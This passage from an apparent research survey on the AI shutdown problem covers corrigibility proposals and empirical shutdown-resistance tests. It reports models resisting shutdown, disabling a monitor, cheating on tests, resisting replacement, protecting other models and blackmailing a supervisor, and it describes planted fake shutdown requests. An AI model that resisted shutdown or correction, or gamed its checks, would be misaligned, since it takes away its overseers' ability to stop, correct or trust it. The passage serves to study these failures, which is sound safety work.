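Neither measure distinguishes these last two agents. Value of control over the switch is zero for both, since they can already choose between a switch that follows the human and one that does nothing. Both have an instrumental control incentive, one agent to keep the switch working and the other to bypass it. Value of control over the human's decision is positive, however, when the human can err. At $r=0.5$ and $e=0.1$, the agent gets 4 by waiting and would get 5 if it could make the human's choices reliable, so it can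 gain up to 1 if the human has better information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar pattern in a more realistic model, where the human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake and the agent's beliefs about $U_a$ follow a bell curve. If the average of $U_a$ is zero, waiting is optimal however error-prone the human is. Otherwise, a confident agent facing an error-prone enough human acts without permission if it expects the action to be good, and switches itself off if it expects the action to be bad. An agent that is certain of $U_a$ defers only to a perfectly rational human. Sometimes we want an agent not to defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

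The main weakness is that the agent needs the right kind of uncertainty. As the agent learns more, $r$ approaches 1 and the agent tolerates fewer human errors, which is a problem if what it has learned is wrong. In Carey and Everitt's example, there are two possible operators, and manipulation distorts their requests differently. The agent manipulates the operator, then decodes the distorted request using the operator model it thinks more likely. If that model is wrong, the human's expected utility is −2/3, whereas an agent that followed the request without manipulating the operator would achieve 2/3 with either operator.

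### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own proposal begins by giving the agent a free way to refuse shutdown. The agent then has no reason to do anything costly to prevent a request, such as disabling the switch. The second step rewards each action as if the agent were going to refuse, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus for accepting. If $a_0$ means taking action $a$ while refusing updates, and $a_1$ means taking it while accepting them, the new reward is

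$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i=1),$$

where $Q(s,a_0)$ is the total future reward the agent could expect, under its original goal, from taking the action and refusing. The agent considers only this immediate reward, and receives it after choosing an action but before carrying it out. The same method applies to any change to the agent's goal, with shutdown as one example.

For the agent with $c=1$, the values are:

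| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| work, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| work, accept shutdown | 6 | $10+\delta$ |
| disable, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| disable, accept shutdown | 9 | $9+\delta$ |

If the agent receives its reward before the off-switch can take effect, no path leads from the switch to utility, so value of control and the instrumental control incentive are both zero. The agent works and accepts shutdown. Unlike utility indifference, this design needs no extra reward that depends on whether shutdown happens.

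The free refusal has to work reliably, though. If refusing fails with probability $m$, working while refusing is worth $10-4m$, and disabling the switch is still worth 9. Once $m$ exceeds 0.25, disabling has the higher predicted value, and the transformed goal rewards it. Hudson also notes that the method doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so loses no value, so designers should make sure that interfering with the update channel loses at least a little.

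Hudson proves that the transformed goal makes the agent accept updates and doesn't reduce its performance before the first update request. The proof assumes an action has the same effects on the environment whichever goal the agent has. An extended version penalizes the agent for creating other agents that would resist updates, but it assumes the designers already know which actions would create them.

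Hudson's first experiment adapts the off-switch task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent crosses two tiles on its way to a goal. Each tile shuts it down with probability 0.9 unless the agent has pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile is an official channel for shutdown requests, so the agent should disable only the other. Hudson trained five versions of the agent 64 times each. With both tiles active, the version with the transformed goal accepted an official shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, close to the 90 per cent in which one would be sent. No other version exceeded 10 per cent, including one whose reward for shutdown was four times its reward for reaching the goal.

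The version that could not refuse official requests disabled the official tile in 62.5 per cent of runs. When the unofficial tile was already off, the rate rose to about 80 per cent. The compliant agent in the previous section behaves the same way, blocking requests because it would have to obey them.

In the second experiment, the agent collects ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The standard agent refused about 95 per cent of these updates. The version that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.33 per run where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.82 for the standard agent. With the transformed goal, agents accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of runs. A large reward for accepting did almost as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96 per cent, but reached only 74 per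 cent where fruit was scarce.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models using only prompts. He gave the models coding tests they could pass only by cheating, a monitor that would shut them down if it noticed, and a command that turned the monitor off. The models used the command 73 per cent of the time when told to pass the tests without getting caught, and 1 per cent of the time when told to act as though they would disable the monitor without actually disabling it. This is weak evidence for the transformation itself, since the second prompt told the models to leave the monitor on. They cheated on about nine tasks in ten under both prompts, as expected, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal.

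### Cutting a path and equalising payoffs

Utility indifference leaves every arrow in the diagram and makes the two outcomes equally good. By the graphical criterion, the diagram still admits an instrumental control incentive, and only the numerical values prevent one. The lock, causal indifference, path-specific objectives and the corrigibility transformation each remove an arrow, so no choice of values can restore the incentive as long as the diagram is correct. This difference matters if the agent can gain more in deployment than the designers planned for, for example if running to the end is worth 100 instead of 10 while interference still reduces utility by 1.

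| Proposal | Value of control | Incentive | If running is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch out of reach | 4 | no | would pay up to 40 for a new route |
| utility indifference | 0 | no | blocks, if the payment is still 10 |
| causal indifference, path-specific objective | 4 | no | leaves the switch alone |
| POST with Neutrality+ | not defined | acts as if absent | leaves the switch alone |
| off-switch game, rational human | 0 | yes, to keep the switch | still waits |
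| corrigibility transformation | 0 | no | accepts, if refusal fails less than 2.5% of the time |

With the old payment of 10, the agent using utility indifference gets 64 by leaving the request alone and 99 by blocking it, so it has an incentive to block. Recalculating the payment would remove this incentive, but the designers would have to know that the stakes had changed. The agent with a path-specific objective compares 60 with 59 and still works. In the off-switch game, multiplying the value of good and bad actions by ten does not change the condition $e < 1-r$.

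Removing an arrow from the objective doesn't require knowing how much the agent values running, but it does require knowing every path by which shutdown affects utility. If the agent's learned model predicts reward from a log that always matched the switch in training, as in the earlier example, holding the switch fixed in the calculation doesn't remove the path through the log. Equalising payoffs doesn't require a complete list of paths, because a correct compensation term covers everything the agent loses when a request arrives, whether through the log or any other route.

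## What shutdown tests on AI agents measure

We could calculate both measures in the running example because we chose the probabilities and utilities. Nobody can do this for a language-model agent, a program in which a model trained on text uses tools such as a command line to carry out tasks. Researchers instead tell such an agent that a shutdown is coming, or ask it to stop, and record what it does.

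The result of a shutdown test depends on three features. First, if shutdown keeps the agent from completing its task, there is a path from the switch to utility. Second, if the agent can affect the switch or the shutdown request, there is a path from its decision to the switch. Third, interfering may carry a penalty, like $c$ in the example. For a model trained to follow instructions, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown is part of this penalty.

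A test that varies none of these features measures how often agents resist shutdown but gives little idea why. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and finds this problem in both. Their scenarios were so striking that the results don't yet show whether the agents displayed instrumental self-preservation or simpler behaviour that the scenario itself triggered.

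### Interrupting a list of maths problems

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the models used a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they learned that using it again would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

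Shutdown would have prevented the models from finishing their task, and they could affect the shutdown mechanism. Without any instruction to allow shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow it reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

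The instructions may have worked by attaching too large a penalty to interference. But the models may also have inferred from them that the user cared less about the answers than the models had assumed, so that they no longer lost anything by being shut down. In the running example, either raising $c$ from 0 to 6 or lowering $v$ from 10 to 0 would stop the agent from disabling its switch, but only raising $c$ would leave its instrumental control incentive in place.

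Researchers at Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explain much of the effect. They told three leading models that shutdown took priority and that they should comply by continuing to use the command. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, this eliminated the resistance, even when the models also learned that a more capable system would replace them. In another version, the request to shut down came after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time.

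That last version removes the path from the switch to the task. At least in this setting, the result is evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake, but not against an instrumental control incentive. A model that stays on only to finish its maths problems would lose that incentive once it had finished them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives further reasons not to infer a catastrophic risk from this experiment. The experiment used a single task, which involved no serious harm, and resistance was hard to eliminate mainly in Grok 4.

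### Asking an agent to stop in the middle of its work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) turns existing records of agents' work into shutdown tests. It cuts a record off at some point, inserts a shutdown request and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or have the test program check the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

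The study tested seven models with six wordings of the request, at ten points in each of 50 records from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 evaluations. Non-compliance averaged 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, where they carry out command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any collection.

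An agent may ignore a shutdown request because it doubts that the request came from its overseer. Biyani and colleagues had earlier run a smaller version of the test in which the request was unsigned plain text. They also planted false requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks, and stopping in response to these was a mistake. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

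| Model | Non-compliance, signature check available | Non-compliance, no signature | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

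Fable 5's results in the other two columns suggest that its moderate resistance without signatures came from caution about who had sent the message. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks compliant in the first two columns, but it also stopped for most of the false requests. A test without verification therefore can't separate how readily a model stops from how readily it accepts a message's claims.

Signatures did not remove all non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request, compared with 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the explanations that agents gave for not stopping. These are the main categories, as shares of the non-compliant responses:

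| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| the task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| the work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| accepts the request, but selects "defer" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| none | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

The responses that fit an incentive to control the off-switch are those in which the agent put the task first or expressed a wish to finish it. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed a request and then postponed shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its completed fix. Agents that accepted the request but chose "defer" probably weren't resisting. Most of the responses in which an agent called a request suspicious came from Qwen, and the agent used the signature check in few of them. These responses are weak evidence about motive, because a model's explanation may not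 be what caused its behaviour, and about half of the responses on SWE-bench included no explanation.

The wording of the requests provides some evidence about the path from the switch to the task. One request stated that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes, which removes most of the reason to continue. It produced the least non-compliance in all three collections. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain instruction to stop. But the requests also differed in other ways, and in the runs without signatures a request from a human overseer produced the least non-compliance.

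Every request in *ShutdownMod* arrives regardless of what the agent did earlier, so the test covers only the decision whether to comply, which is $D_2$ in the shutdown problem with two decisions. The agent in that example that blocks requests but obeys any that arrive would get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would count as fully compliant. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where agents could tamper with it, as Schlatter and colleagues did.

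The test also measures only the agent's answer. The program blocks any task commands the agent issues, and a reply of "terminate" doesn't show that a process has ended permanently. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) makes the related point that stopping one part of a deployed agent system may leave the activity running elsewhere.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimates were 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts from real use.

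### Changing what interference gains and costs

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closer to varying the parts of the diagram separately. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In two tasks, the shortcut is to interfere with a shutdown control. In the first, the agent has to preserve a training run before a cost limit ends it. In the second, it has to finish some analyses before its virtual machine shuts down. The official procedure in both includes asking for an extension.

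Each task has eight versions. In the standard version, the rules forbid the shortcut and the official procedure works. Another version permits the shortcut, which lowers $c$. A third permits it but makes it useless, which removes the gain. A fourth forbids the shortcut and blocks the official procedure, so the agent can't succeed without breaking the rules.

Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, and 85 per cent of the cases occurred in three of the seven tasks. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

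Blocking the official procedure is like raising $p$ in the running example. An agent that can get an extension will probably finish anyway, so it gains little by disabling the shutdown control. If it can't get one, it loses the whole task by leaving the control alone. We would expect this increase if the models used the shortcut because it was useful. However, the figure combines all seven tasks, most of which have nothing to do with shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also mean their label for the behaviour to describe the action, not its cause.

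A more direct way to measure the strength of a motive is to see what an agent will give up for it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had models choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a consequence such as shutdown, with a severity between 0 and 10. A model could avoid shutdown by giving up one point. A model that weighed the extra point against the consequence should choose 3 when the severity was low and switch to 2 above some threshold.

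Few models did this. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six consequences, which also included deletion, more human oversight and, as a reward for choosing 2, free time. They found a coherent trade-off in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, and detected no trade-off in 26. They also compared the final round of a game to a game with several rounds. An agent that avoids shutdown to collect more points should avoid it more strongly when rounds remain, but the results didn't fit that explanation.

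This makes either measure hard to apply to such models, because both assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. If a model has no stable trade-off between shutdown and points, there is no definite $pv$ to compare with $c$. But the numbers game is very artificial, and a model might make more consistent choices about a task it is actually working on.

### Decisions about replacement

Most tests so far give the agent a task that shutdown would interrupt. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, test for self-preservation bias without such a task. They ask a model whether to replace one AI system with another that has slightly better average test scores. The model answers twice from the same scores, first in the role of the current system and then as its proposed replacement. Its self-preservation rate is how often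 it recommends keeping the current system in the first role but replacing that system in the second.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, but it would also vote against its own role in both answers 25 per cent of the time, which the models hardly ever did.

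A model that argued for whichever system it was playing would score 100 per cent even if it had no concern for survival. To check for this, Migliarini and colleagues also had each model judge the scenarios as a neutral evaluator. When models played the replacement, their recommendations mostly matched their neutral ones. When high-scoring models played the current system, their recommendations often didn't match, which suggests that the inconsistency comes mainly from resisting replacement. However, when the two systems' scores were very close, the neutral evaluator also tended to recommend keeping the current one, so some of the reluctance is ordinary caution about switching.

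Instructions mattered here too. Telling one Qwen model to accept replacement reduced its rate from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent, and reduced the rate for a version trained to reason at length from 33.2 to 3.2 per cent. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system, which might make replacement seem less of a loss, lowered the rates less, to 67.9 and 16.7 per cent.

Migliarini and colleagues say that their rate measures choices under constraint, not the motives behind them. A low rate is also ambiguous. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered under its own name, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores, so its consistency may come more from deference than from weighing the evidence.

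Anthropic's blackmail experiment, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), also threatens a model with replacement. In one scenario, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail in a version where the replacement would pursue the same goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that models sometimes reasoned about their value to the organization. An agent that believes its replacement would serve the company worse has a path from the switch to the task in its own model of the situation, even if the replacement shares its goals. The review also notes that the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal.

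Some models also act to protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), the University of California researchers who found this suggest that the models may be generally averse to harming other agents. Fortune also reports that the models may be reproducing patterns from human writing. If a model can acquire such habits from its training data, it could resist its own shutdown for similar reasons, without calculating that staying on helps with its task.

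### Whether models can derive the incentive

Clark tested whether models could work out the argument for resisting shutdown from its premises, and published the procedure and scoring rules before running any model. Clark gave the models a short description of an agent with a settled goal that takes time to achieve, humans who can override the agent, and no corrective value, in the agent's view, in being overridden. Clark then asked what followed. A full answer had to conclude, without relying on what the goal is, that possible intervention lowers the agent's expected success. It also had to state that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective.

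In a pilot with eight models, none met all three criteria, because Clark required an explicit remark that the goal's content didn't matter. All eight identified the expected loss, but only five inferred a reason to act on it. The other three objected that the description put the override outside the agent's control, which is in effect the difference between value of control and an instrumental control incentive.

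For the main test, Clark separated the humans' power to intervene, which the agent can't change, from how likely they are to use it, which the agent may be able to change. Six of the eight models then gave the full argument in most of their answers, the minimum Clark had set in advance for calling the argument derivable by current systems. Of the 79 answers, 60 stated the incentive without hedging. If hedged answers were read more leniently, the result would rise to all eight models. The sample was small, the token limit cut off seventeen answers, and the only scorer was an AI model that knew which system had written each answer.

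The test shows that most of these models can follow the reasoning when given the premises. As Clark says, it shows nothing about what any deployed system wants. A model could derive the incentive for an imaginary agent and still stop whenever its own operator asked.

### Crossing the task with access to the switch

The experiments vary different parts of the diagram:

| Test | Does shutdown cost the task? | What can the agent affect? | Cost of interfering |
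|---|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | yes | the shutdown mechanism | varied by instructions |
| Google DeepMind's reply | varied by timing | the shutdown mechanism | varied by instructions |
| Biyani and colleagues | yes, unless cancelled | only its own response | disobeying the request |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | varied by blocking the official route | the shutdown control, in two tasks | varied by permission |
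| Mikaelson and colleagues | varied by rounds left | whether shutdown occurs | one or two points |
| Migliarini and colleagues | no task to lose | a recommendation about replacement | varied by instructions |

None of these tests compares an agent that can reach its off-switch with one that can't but is otherwise in the same position. Yet value of control and the instrumental control incentive differ most clearly in that comparison.

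An experiment to separate them could start with a 40 per cent chance of shutdown before the agent finishes a task worth 10 points. In half of the runs, shutdown would lose the work. In the other half, a second copy would resume from a saved state and earn the same points, so shutdown would cost the agent nothing. Within each half, some agents would have a way to change the switch at a cost of $c$ points and others would have none, and every agent would know which situation it was in. If the points are the agent's utility, the predictions are:

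| Condition | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| work lost, switch out of reach | 4 | no | no |
| work lost, $c=6$ | 4 | yes | no |
| work lost, $c=3$ | 3 | yes | yes |
| work lost, $c=1$ | 1 | yes | yes |
| work saved, switch out of reach | 0 | no | no |
| work saved, $c=1$ | 0 | no | no |

The predictions differ when $c$ is lowered. If resistance followed the value of control, it would become less common as $c$ fell. If the incentive were enough to cause resistance, changing $c$ would make no difference. The comparison of $pv$ with $c$ predicts that the agent will start to resist when $c$ drops below 4. The experimenters could also open a route to the switch for agents that had none, attach a penalty to using it, and lower the penalty step by step. The highest penalty at which an agent used the route would estimate its original value of control.

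Points may not be what a language model cares about, so the experiment needs a comparison that doesn't involve shutdown. The same agents could give up points to remove an ordinary fault, such as an unreliable server, that has a 40 per cent chance of destroying their work. A model that would give up as many as 4 points to prevent either the shutdown or the fault is probably protecting its task. If it would give up more points to prevent the shutdown than the fault, that would suggest that it also values staying on, or has learned a habit of resisting. If it would give up fewer, that would suggest that it is reluctant to interfere with its overseers. Resisting shutdown when its work is safe would also point to a motive other than the task, provided that the model understood and believed the arrangement.

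Every run should use the same signed request and clear statement of what takes priority. Otherwise a difference between conditions might come from doubt about the sender or confusion about the instructions. A very strong instruction could suppress resistance everywhere, as it nearly did with Grok 4, so experimenters would need to repeat the whole design with weaker instructions and with explicit permission to change the switch. This would also help distinguish between the two explanations of Schlatter and colleagues' results. With permission and a low enough $c$, a model that had complied because $c$ was too high would start to resist, while a model that had complied because finishing the task no longer had value for it would continue to allow shutdown.
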